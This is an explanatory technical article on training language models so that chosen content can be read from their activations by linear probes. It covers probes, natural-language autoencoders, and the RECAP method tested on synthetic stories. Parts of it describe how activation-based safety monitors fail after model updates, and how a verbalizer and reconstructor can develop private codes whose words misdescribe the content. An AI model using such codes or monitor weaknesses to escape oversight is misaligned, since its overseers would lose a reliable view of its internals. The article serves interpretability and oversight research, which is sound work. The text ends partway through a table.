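# Training neural networks so that chosen content is linearly decodable from their activations

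## What it means for content to be linearly decodable

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, each a list of unlabeled numbers. To find out what information about the input a network holds at some stage, for instance whether a certain word occurred earlier in a text, researchers usually fit a small classifier to those numbers. How well this works depends on how the network happened to arrange the information as it learned. Training for decodability is meant to make this more reliable. The developer chooses the information in advance and trains the network itself so that a very simple classifier can recover it. The main use is oversight, because someone who can read a fact directly from a model's internals can check the model's statements against it.

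### Activations and probes

A network consists of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A language model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word, runs each layer at every position in the text, so it produces one list of numbers per layer and position. This list is the activation, or hidden state, written h. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, h has 768 numbers. The tap is the layer and position at which someone reads h.

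The simplest tool for reading h is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps the total w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. The result p estimates the probability that the content is present, for example, that the word "harbour" occurred in the passage. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. To fit w and b without changing the model's own weights, a researcher runs the model on many labelled passages, saves the activations, and uses an optimiser to lower the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a passage that contains the word and −log(1 − p) for one that doesn't.

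A linear probe's accuracy on the passages used to fit it is weak evidence that the content is linearly decodable. With 768 weights and a constant, a probe can reproduce any labels on 769 passages, even random ones, unless the activations all lie in one hyperplane. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) warns that a probe with too many inputs may overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless. The score that matters is therefore the one on held-out passages, which were not used to fit the probe.

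That score is often the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC). It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three passages with the word get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two passages without it get 0.5 and 0.2. The probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The measure suits rare content. If a word occurs in 2 of 100 passages, a classifier that always outputs "absent" is right 98% of the time but has an AUC of 0.5.

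Intermediate accuracies are common. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports 0.77 to 0.80 for decoding words in the recent text from a Pythia-160M that was not trained for decodability, and up to 1.000 from copies that were. The term "linearly decodable" is therefore of little use without a stated accuracy.

### A product that no linear probe can read

Take a model whose activation has just two numbers, h = (a, b). Each is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the content to be read is the product ab. Here is about the best a linear probe can do, guessing +1 when its score is above zero:

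| a | b | ab | score a + b − 1 | guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1, right |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1, right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1, right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1, wrong |

No choice of weights classifies all four combinations of a and b correctly. The probe's score is s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, where c is a constant, so s(+1, +1) + s(−1, −1) and s(+1, −1) + s(−1, +1) both equal 2c. A perfect probe needs positive scores where ab = +1 and negative scores where ab = −1, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

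The AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, even for a probe that gets three cases in four right. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves ab unchanged but reverses the sign of w₁a + w₂b, so every pair that the probe orders correctly has a mirror image that it orders wrongly.

Yet nothing is missing from h. A reader that can multiply gets every case.

Now suppose the model also stores the product in a third coordinate, so that h = (a, b, ab). A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) then recovers the product exactly. The third coordinate rearranges the information but adds none in the technical sense, because ab can be computed from a and b. Alain and Bengio illustrate the same point with a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of image data. The dump contains more information, but a person could quickly recognize a lion only from the photograph.

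If the model instead keeps only b, the product is +1 half of the time for either value of b, so every reader, linear or not, is at chance. Changing the model's weights can fix this, provided that a is still available in its input.

Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, provides a real example close to the product example. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes recover the board position from its activations, and that linear probes do poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared two ways of labelling the board for the same eight-layer network. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, a linear probe reached at most 75.0% accuracy at any layer, against 98.7% for a nonlinear one. A linear probe reached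 99.6% when discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of by colour.

Players take turns, so colour is in effect the product of ownership and whose turn it is, which would explain why a linear probe has trouble with it. (Nothing follows from the match between 75.0% and three cases in four. The Othello probe has three classes, and always guessing the commonest state of each square already scores 61.8%.)

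### Presence and linear accessibility

Whether Othello-GPT represents the board linearly depends on the label. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use this case among others to argue that such claims have no definite meaning until they specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. Given these four, they call a feature linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b can predict it from the activation h, as Wh + b, with an average loss of at most ε over the dataset. If the loss is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, this means an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.

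Linear decodability is distinct from whether the information is present at all. A more expressive probe gives a better estimate of presence, while a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to extract the information. The two probes can give different results in natural language as well as in board games. The survey cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, in several languages. So a failed linear probe does not show that the content is absent. Nor can any probe alone establish whether the model uses the content.

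One reason to prefer linear readers, even though nonlinear ones find more, is that they are easier and faster to fit. Fitting a linear probe with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Once Alain and Bengio had saved an image classifier's activations to disk, they could process about 6,000 examples a second, compared with about 100 when they ran the classifier itself.

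The more important reason is that a powerful reader may compute the content itself. A nonlinear reader that scores 100% on h = (a, b) has learned to multiply. Its success shows that a and b were in the activation, but not whether the model ever computed their product. The problem is worse with text, because a large reader could work out the answer from an activation that retains most of a passage's words. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang raised this objection in 2019 and proposed control tasks to separate how much of a score comes from the representation and how much from the probe's capacity. A linear probe can still overfit, but it can't multiply two coordinates or parse a sentence.

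Linear decodability also matters inside the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper on how networks pack many features into few neurons, points out that a typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinearity. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a linear feature in a single step. If a linear probe can read some content, later layers could read it just as easily.

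Linear decoding requires more neurons than decoding with an arbitrary algorithm. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number needed, assuming that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and that at most k of the m possible features are active in any one input. If the decoder can use any algorithm, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons are enough. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k²·log m are enough.

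The cause is interference, meaning that the probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to the probe's weights. Up to k of these errors can have the same sign and add up, so the direct way to keep the total error below ε is to keep each one below about ε/k. Adding a constant and a nonlinear output function to the probe does not help much, because the lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features read by a linear classifier.

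These are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, and they don't predict what any particular trained network will do. The number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer as long as few are active at once, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add some. Having many active at once requires a wider layer.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that any particular content will end up in linear form. The survey lists many features that do, including sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places, but also exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. For relations between things, frequency in the training data seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a linear form for pairs that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive.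 A developer who needs to read particular content may therefore be unable to decode it linearly without changing the training.

### From the task label to chosen content

Researchers trained hidden layers directly before the term "linear probe" existed. One example is GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier that Google entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues were concerned that the error signal would fade on its way back from the output to the early layers, so they attached auxiliary classifiers at two points in the middle. Each was a small convolutional network that predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output. They added the classifiers' losses to the total with a weight of 0.3 during training and removed the classifiers afterwards. Later control experiments showed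 that the benefit was modest, around 0.5%, and that one auxiliary classifier was enough to get it.

In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) put a classifier on every hidden layer, typically a linear one (a support vector machine or a softmax). They reasoned that a classifier does better on better features, so its loss can serve as a proxy for the quality of the layer beneath it, and training can improve that quality directly. They called the added loss terms companion objectives because they use the same class label as the output. Each term drops to zero once the loss at its layer falls below a set threshold, so a hidden layer only has to be good enough and training gives priority to the output. They reported faster convergence and lower test error. In a retrospective talk, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) phrased their original question as "can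 we force intermediate layers to learn classifiable features?"

Alain and Bengio used the same kind of classifier as a probe, but blocked its error signal from reaching the network's weights. They compared probes to thermometers, which measure a temperature without (ideally) changing it. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last. The training loss acts directly only on the output, so they regard this orderly decline across the middle layers as a by-product.

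On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high probe score therefore does not by itself show what training did, and any claim about the effect of training needs a comparison model.

Alain and Bengio also mentioned the possibility of training a model so that some layers become *less* useful to linear classifiers, and noted that the probe would then no longer be non-invasive. The method described here trains layers to become more useful to linear classifiers, with labels that can be for something other than the task. Alain and Bengio had already observed that a probe can use any set of labels. In deep supervision the model itself learns from the loss of the added classifiers, but the two networks above used only the task's labels. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) came closer to this method. It trained hidden layers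 at different depths of an image network on labels for chosen intermediate concepts, as steps towards a main task that the network learned at the same time.

The remaining step is to choose content because someone wants to read it, whether or not it helps with the task. Dingeto contrasts this with deep supervision, where the hidden layer learns the task label instead of external content that should stay decodable. The developer usually attaches a small linear predictor, called a head, to the tap and trains it to predict the chosen information, called the designated content. The head's loss is added to the ordinary loss of the target model (the model whose activations someone will later read). Because the error signal now flows back into the target model, that model can learn to add its equivalent of the third coordinate ab, or to keep an a that it would otherwise have dropped.

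A head trained together with the model is not an independent measure of decodability, because the two may adapt to each other in ways that no other decoder could exploit. Dingeto therefore measures decodability only with fresh probes, fitted on separate data after the model has been trained.

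## Why a better reader cannot add content to a frozen model

A better reader helps when the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights are left unchanged, already hold the content. It cannot recover content that the activations lack or make the content more linearly decodable than it already is. Building a better reader would still be easier than training the model so that a probe can read it, because training takes computing power and alters a system that people may already rely on.

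### Two ceilings

At a given tap, a frozen model's activation is a fixed function h(x) of the input x. For a given distribution of labelled inputs, each choice of weights w and constant b gives a linear probe a certain accuracy, so the maximum achievable accuracy is fixed. More labelled passages or a better optimiser can bring a fitted probe closer to that maximum but cannot raise it, although a score on a small held-out set may exceed it by luck. The same is true of AUC. The AUC of 0.77 to 0.80 that Dingeto measured on an ordinary Pythia-160M is a rough lower bound on the maximum for that tap. A better-fitted probe might have scored somewhat higher, but only a change to the model could have changed the maximum.

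A nonlinear reader can exceed the linear ceiling, but there is a second ceiling that applies to every reader. Let Y be the content, such as whether a word occurred, and let g(h) be whatever the reader produces from h, whether a number or a paragraph of text. The mutual information I(Y; h) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Y. By a standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality,

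I(Y; g(h)) ≤ I(Y; h)

The proof expands the information in h and g(h) together in two ways:

I(Y; h, g(h)) = I(Y; h) + I(Y; g(h) | h) = I(Y; g(h)) + I(Y; h | g(h))

The term I(Y; g(h) | h) is zero because g(h) is computed from h and so adds no information about Y once h is known. The term I(Y; h | g(h)) cannot be negative. So I(Y; h) is at least as large as I(Y; g(h)).

The inequality also covers a reader that is a language model sampling its output at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to Y and the reader has no access to the input except through h. General knowledge, such as knowledge of shipping, may help a reader interpret h, but if a passage with "harbour" and a passage without it produce the same h, no reader can tell them apart.

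Suppose a word occurs in half of all passages and h provides 0.5 bits of information about whether a given passage contains it. Half a bit of uncertainty remains, so Fano's inequality, which relates remaining uncertainty to error, implies that any reader is wrong at least 11% of the time.

In the earlier example, where h = (a, b) and the content is the product ab, h contains the full bit of information about it, so a reader that multiplies a and b can reach the information ceiling. The product is then linear in the reader's features. But h has not changed and the product is still not linear in h, so the target model's next layer still has to do the multiplication.

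The information ceiling is hard to measure in a real network. An activation consists of hundreds or thousands of high-precision numbers, which could retain traces of almost any input word that are too faint for any trainable reader to use. Researchers therefore estimate the ceiling from the best readers they can build. If all of these readers fail, the content is probably missing or nearly unusable, but their failure doesn't prove it.

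A reader of a frozen model can still have a lot of room to improve. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a reader for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions about the model from those concepts alone. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter (a small trainable addition to its weight matrices), but the Llama model that supplies the activations stays frozen. With more training data, the reader generally got better at questions about what the model had assumed about its user, and it eventually matched a decoder that received the full activations. Since the model itself didn't change, the improvement came from better use of information already in its activations.

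### Natural-language autoencoders

Some readers of frozen models produce free text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a prominent example from Anthropic, the natural-language autoencoder. It is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the target model as a frozen copy.

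The researchers rescale the activation h and insert it into the verbalizer's fixed prompt where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reconstructor, which consists of the model's layers up to the tap, reads the explanation and applies a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to its own last activation to produce ĥ, an estimate of h.

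Both models learn to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor does this by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error signal cannot flow back through sampled text. For the open models, the researchers used GRPO, a method that samples several explanations of the same activation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for an explanation is higher when the reconstructor's output is closer to h.

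The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a KL penalty, a loss term that keeps the verbalizer's output probabilities close to what they were after this first stage.

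An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The explanations also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's themes held up more often than claims about its details, and Anthropic reads the explanations for their themes instead of relying on single claims.

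Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the test itself. A good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but a false description can identify it too.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on Anthropic's released pair for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model compared the explanations with the source text and found 92.6% of their assertions unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 98.0% of the time. Even a wrong name gives the judge a lot of information about what comes next if it is from the right subject area.

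### An audit of single claims

Dingeto tested whether the reconstruction depends on the specific claims in an explanation. The audit used a released pair for layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and ordinary web text. A language model picked out the salient specific claims in each explanation. For each of these claims, another model rewrote the explanation, replacing only that claim with a false one. For example, it might change a claim that a letter came from Lisbon to say that it came from Oslo. The reconstructor then processed both versions. A claim counted as grounded if changing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold.

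The score in this audit differs from the fraction of variance explained. It measures how closely the direction of ĥ matches that of h:

score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the floor is the average cosine when each ĥ is paired with the wrong activation. So a score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The original explanations averaged 0.84, which is not comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 for the Claude models.

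Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% were grounded:

| Drop in score required | Share of claims grounded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

An edit that also changes text around the intended claim lowers the score for the wrong reason. One candidate editing model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases, and its faulty edits inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model Dingeto used for the reported figures got 99.3% of its edits right.

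The 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control that appended and reranked topics, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded specifics at the same rate, which is only a guess, the true share would be about 7.5%. The score may be insensitive partly because explanations often mention the same thing several times, so changing one mention leaves the others for the reconstructor to use.

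The score seems to depend mainly on the overall meaning of the text. Paraphrasing an explanation lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. So the reconstructor relies on the content words as a group and hardly at all on any one detail.

Dingeto also fitted linear probes directly to the activations. At a single position, the probes recovered about 6% of specific facts and about 18% of gist, after correction for chance. Averaging the activations over positions raised the figure for gist to as much as 50%. The figure for specifics stayed the same at every layer from 16 to 27. These results are stronger evidence than the 2% about what a better reader could achieve, because they don't depend on what the verbalizer mentions or how the reconstructor responds to an edit.

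Dingeto concludes that most of the specifics are absent from the tap. The nonlinear reconstructor did no better than the linear probe, which supports this conclusion but does not settle it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a verbalizer may in principle access nonlinearly stored information that a linear probe would miss. A nonlinear probe trained on these particular facts would be a more direct test. Dingeto therefore limits the result to reconstruction-style readers.

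Other ways of reading the same frozen model can do somewhat better. Dingeto took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token and applied the model's own output layer to the activations. The true value was among the top 50 tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the verbalizer reads, and in 10.1% at layer 27. Reading from a different layer has its own limit, which may be higher, but even at layer 27 about nine in ten of the missed values were outside the top 50.

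One could also change the input by appending a question such as "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" and reading the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the model may then draw new inferences from the full text. Even a correct answer is therefore not good evidence of what the activations at the original tap contained.

### Attempts to repair the reader

Dingeto tried two ways of training the verbalizer to make more grounded claims, meaning claims that the reconstruction depends on, but a separate audit of single claims found no improvement. Rejection sampling generated several explanations, kept the best and trained the verbalizer on those. GRPO used a reward for grounding, scored clause by clause. Both methods raised the quantity they were optimising, but at the middle threshold the grounded share was 2.5% after rejection sampling and 2.0% after GRPO,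 compared with 2.1% before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

A third attempt left the verbalizer unchanged and used a judge to choose the most truthful of its five explanations for each activation. This lowered the rate of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%, according to a second, independent judge. Truthful explanations were too rare among the samples for selection to help much.

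One author made these three attempts on one pair of models, so they don't rule out that other training of the reader could work. They do fit the probe results. If an activation doesn't hold a specific fact, rewarding the reader for stating it cannot put it there.

A change to the reader can still make its explanations more reliable. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models with the usual method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas in the original work on Claude models the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. They trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to left or right. The average of those two directions is zero, and so is the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best expected squared error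 is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true statement.

The alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. "Left or right" then helps by ruling out the up and down directions that the noise had made plausible. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

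This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. Flow-NLA changes which parts of h the verbalizer is encouraged to report during training, without changing h. A verbalizer can also become more accurate by leaving out details it would otherwise have invented. This requires no extra information, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular detail.

### When the model changes and the reader does not

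A reader can also fail because of drift, even though the content is still there. If a model keeps training after someone fits a probe to it, the new activations may represent the same content along different directions, which the old probe's weights no longer match.

Dingeto found that probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs tested. Probes also failed when moved between models that differed only in their random seed. Fitting an affine map from the new model's activations to the old model's fixed both problems. To fit the map, Dingeto ran both models on the same inputs and collected about 7,000 pairs of activations. This needs no labels, since the map only has to reproduce the old activations. The map restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, while a pure rotation recovered only about half of it.

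Such a map cannot raise the linear ceiling of the new model. If h_old ≈ A·h_new + c, then the old probe's total becomes

w·(A·h_new + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in h_new plus a constant, so the map and the old probe together form a linear probe on the new activations. This combined probe can't do better than the best linear probe on those activations. Realignment finds suitable weights without labels, but the content must already be in h_new.

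The models Dingeto trained had at most 160 million parameters. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied drift in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan fitted probes to the original models as safety monitors for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that call for refusal. The probes were then tested, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update, for a total of 2,520 combinations including different layers and random seeds.

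Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, caused an AUC loss of at least 0.05 in about 2% of combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters did so in 43%, and training adapters on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. After either kind of adapter training, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70. Monitors for personal information had large drops most often, in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for refusal monitors.

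The content had mostly survived. In a sample of 42 combinations, probes retrained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan then tried label-free realignment on 216 combinations. Of these, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met the criterion for success.

That criterion is lenient, because a monitor counts as repaired if it regains half of the lost AUC or gets back above 0.70. A monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better. For personal information, the repaired monitors reached an AUC of about 0.86, the same as before the update. Maps fitted to wrongly paired activations made performance worse, so the repair depends on matching each new activation to its old counterpart. Duan notes that two models are too few to establish that the result generalises.

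An old probe fails both after drift and when the content is missing. Fitting a fresh probe can usually distinguish the two, because a fresh probe succeeds after drift. In the Qwen audit, the probes were fitted to the same model they read, so there was no drift to correct, but they still recovered few specifics.

### Frozen does not mean pretrained

Dingeto states that decodability training cannot be retrofitted onto a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. This does not rule out starting from a pretrained model, because further training makes h(x) a different function with different ceilings.

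An adapter has the same effect even though it leaves the original weights in place. A layer that multiplied its input by W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are the adapter's two small matrices, so the activations change. Duan's results show that such an update can unintentionally shift activations enough to break a probe. With a suitable loss, an update can also make content readable. Later sections describe further pretraining of Pythia-160M with linear heads, adapters trained together with a hallucination detector, and fine-tuning during which researchers keep refitting the probes.

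So these limits apply mainly to people who can read a model's activations but cannot train it, such as an outside auditor with limited access. They can look for a better place to read from, change the input or build a stronger reader. Anyone who can train the weights, including the user of an open model, can also change what the activations contain.

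## Linear heads trained with the model, tested on synthetic stories

A developer who can train a model can add a term to its loss that falls as chosen content becomes easier to read. RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which Dingeto published in July 2026, does this with linear heads. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the content and obtain a label for it on every training text, such as the place where a story is set.
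2. Choose the tap.
3. Attach a linear head at the tap for each piece of content.
4. Train the model and the heads together on the sum of their losses.
5. Discard the heads.
6. Freeze the model, fit fresh probes to its activations on new texts, and score them on texts held out from the fitting.

Step 4 minimises the following sum over θ and φ together:

L_LM(θ) + w · L_head(h(θ), y; φ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, φ for the heads' weights and y for the labels. L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, L_head is the cross-entropy of the heads' predictions, and w sets how much L_head contributes to the total loss. Dingeto used w = 0.3 for the synthetic stories described below.

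### One gradient step

Take a head for a yes-or-no label, with direction v and constant b. Its total is s = v·h + b, its prediction is p = sigmoid(s), and its loss is the cross-entropy. For either label, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is p − y. The derivative of s with respect to h is v, so the gradient at the activation is

∂L/∂h = (p − y)v

Suppose v = (1, 0), b = 0, and the first coordinate of h is 0.2, so p is 0.55. If the label is 1, the gradient is (−0.45, 0). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 increases the first coordinate from 0.2 to 0.65 and raises p to 0.66. The second coordinate doesn't change because its weight in v is 0.

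Suppose another text produces the same activation but has the label 0. Its gradient is (0.55, 0), so the same step moves its first coordinate to −0.35 and lowers p to 0.41. The two texts' activations were identical before the step and are 1.0 apart along v after it. The gradient shrinks as p approaches the correct label, so texts that the head already classifies correctly and confidently have little further effect.

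The optimiser moves the activation h only indirectly, by changing the weights of the layers up to the tap. It uses the chain rule to find which weight changes would shift h in the desired direction. Each update is a compromise between many texts, and between the heads' losses and the language-modelling loss. Training also changes the head's direction v. Layers above the tap get no error signal from the head, but they adjust to the new activations through the language-modelling loss.

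The added loss can train the model to carry information to the tap only if that information is in the text up to that point. If two texts with different labels are identical up to the tap, h is the same for both whatever the weights are, and their gradients point in opposite directions. When both labels are equally common, the average gradient is (p − 0.5)v, which vanishes at p = 0.5, so the head ends up predicting the base rate.

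A head that chooses among several values, such as twelve places, has one direction v_k for each value k and converts its totals into probabilities p_k that sum to 1. The gradient at the activation is the sum over k of (p_k − y_k)v_k, where y_k is 1 for the correct value and 0 for the others. A step therefore pushes the activation towards the direction of the correct place and away from the directions of the other places, in proportion to the probability the head gave them.

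### Stories with known contents

To test the method where the right answers are certain, Dingeto trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on 120,000 artificial stories. A program wrote each story by filling five slots in a fixed template and adding random filler sentences. Each model has 8 layers, with activations of 256 numbers. The linear heads read the activations at layer 4, at a fixed sentence in the middle of the story.

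| Slot | Possible values | Where it occurs | Status at the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | before and after the tap | retained |
| Place | 12 | before only | faded |
| Object | 12 | before only | faded |
| Activity | 8 | after only | not yet read |
| Ending | 8 | after only | not yet read |

Keeping the name available is useful to an ordinary model because the name comes up again. Carrying the place or the object as far as the tap is less useful. The activity and the ending serve as a control. They come after the tap, and this kind of language model computes each activation only from the current and earlier positions, so the activations at the tap cannot depend on them.

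A second set of stories is about a marketplace, with slots for a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome. It uses two templates, and the position of the tap differs between stories. Dingeto used three random seeds for the first set and two for the marketplace set.

In all five runs, fresh probes decoded the designated content with 100% accuracy. The heads decoded nothing from slots that the model had not yet read. Success there would have meant the experiment was flawed.

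Training the heads with the model raised the ordinary language-modelling loss by 0.001 nats. (A nat is the unit of this loss when it uses natural logarithms.) The story models reach a training perplexity of 1.304, or a loss of about 0.27 nats per token, so the increase is roughly 0.4%. Such a small increase is not very surprising, because specifying the name, place and object takes 11.5 bits, and the activation has 256 numbers with little else to hold, since most of each story is fixed text. The result shows that content can be made readable with little increase in loss when a model has spare capacity, but it doesn't predict the increase for natural text.

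### Why the heads do not grade themselves

Dingeto relies on fresh probes in case the heads and the model adapt to each other. This risk is limited when the head is linear and the labels come from outside the network. If such a head is accurate on held-out stories, its weights are a working linear probe, so the content is linearly decodable by definition.

The head's training loss is much weaker evidence. It may be low because the model and head have memorised the training texts, or because the label is rare and a head that always predicts "absent" does well.

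A fresh linear probe avoids these problems. It can also be fitted to an ordinary model that never had a head, so both models can be tested the same way. For the first set of stories, Dingeto tested the probes only on combinations of slot values that weren't used to fit them, so a probe couldn't score well by memorising whole stories.

### An objective that erases content

RECAP needs labels, which someone has to supply or compute. Dingeto tried an alternative that needs none, training the model so that its activations move closer to their own reconstructions, and found that it removed content that probes had previously been able to read. This happened even though the training would seem to bring the model into line with whatever its reader can express.

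For example, let the activation be h = (a, b), and suppose the reader recovers only a, so that the reconstruction is ĥ = (a, 0). The squared distance between h and ĥ is b², which the model can reduce by shrinking b but not by improving the reader. The gradient with respect to b is 2b, so each gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies b by 0.8, and after 20 steps only about 1% of b is left. The reconstruction is then almost perfect, because the activation contains little that the reader fails to recover.

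This happened at every strength of the added loss that Dingeto tested, whatever the initial weights. Perplexity did not change, so the ordinary loss did not preserve the content. One likely reason is that these models don't need the place or the object at the tap to predict the rest of the story. Dingeto compares the effect to a known failure in self-supervised image learning, where a network trained to give matching outputs for two versions of an image can do so by giving the same output for every image.

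Refitted probes also lost accuracy, so this collapse differs from drift, in which a refitted probe recovers the content. Dingeto concludes that the information is gone, but failed linear probes alone are not enough to establish that.

In RECAP, the label comes from the story, so the model cannot change it. If the activations for "forest" and "market" become more alike, the heads predict less accurately and the loss rises. The heads also train alongside the model, so they adjust as its activations drift.

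### Private codes

A probe can read only the slots it was fitted to, whereas a verbalizer produces text about the whole activation. Dingeto therefore trained a new verbalizer and reconstructor for each story model. Dingeto first gave both supervised training on correct descriptions of complete stories, then ran rounds of rejection sampling that favoured explanations with good reconstructions.

Because the stories' contents are known, every claim in an explanation can be classified as true or false and as grounded or ungrounded, in the same sense of "grounded" as in the Qwen audit. When a claim is grounded but false, the reconstructor depends on a word that misdescribes the story. Dingeto calls such a word a private code if only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer relies on it.

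The verbalizer and reconstructor could learn a code in which words don't have their usual meanings. For example, the verbalizer might write "market" for every story set in a forest and "forest" for every story set in a market. If the reconstructor learned the same reversed convention, reconstruction would work as well as it would with the correct words, so training would not push the models to undo the reversal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) relates such codes to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a signal means whatever the two players have come to use it for.

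In one held-out story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. After the tap, she juggles and finds a bead. The table gives the explanations Dingeto obtained from an ordinary model and a RECAP model, and how much the reconstruction score dropped when each word was replaced. The threshold for grounding was 0.05.

| Slot | Truth | Ordinary model | Drop | RECAP model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
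| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

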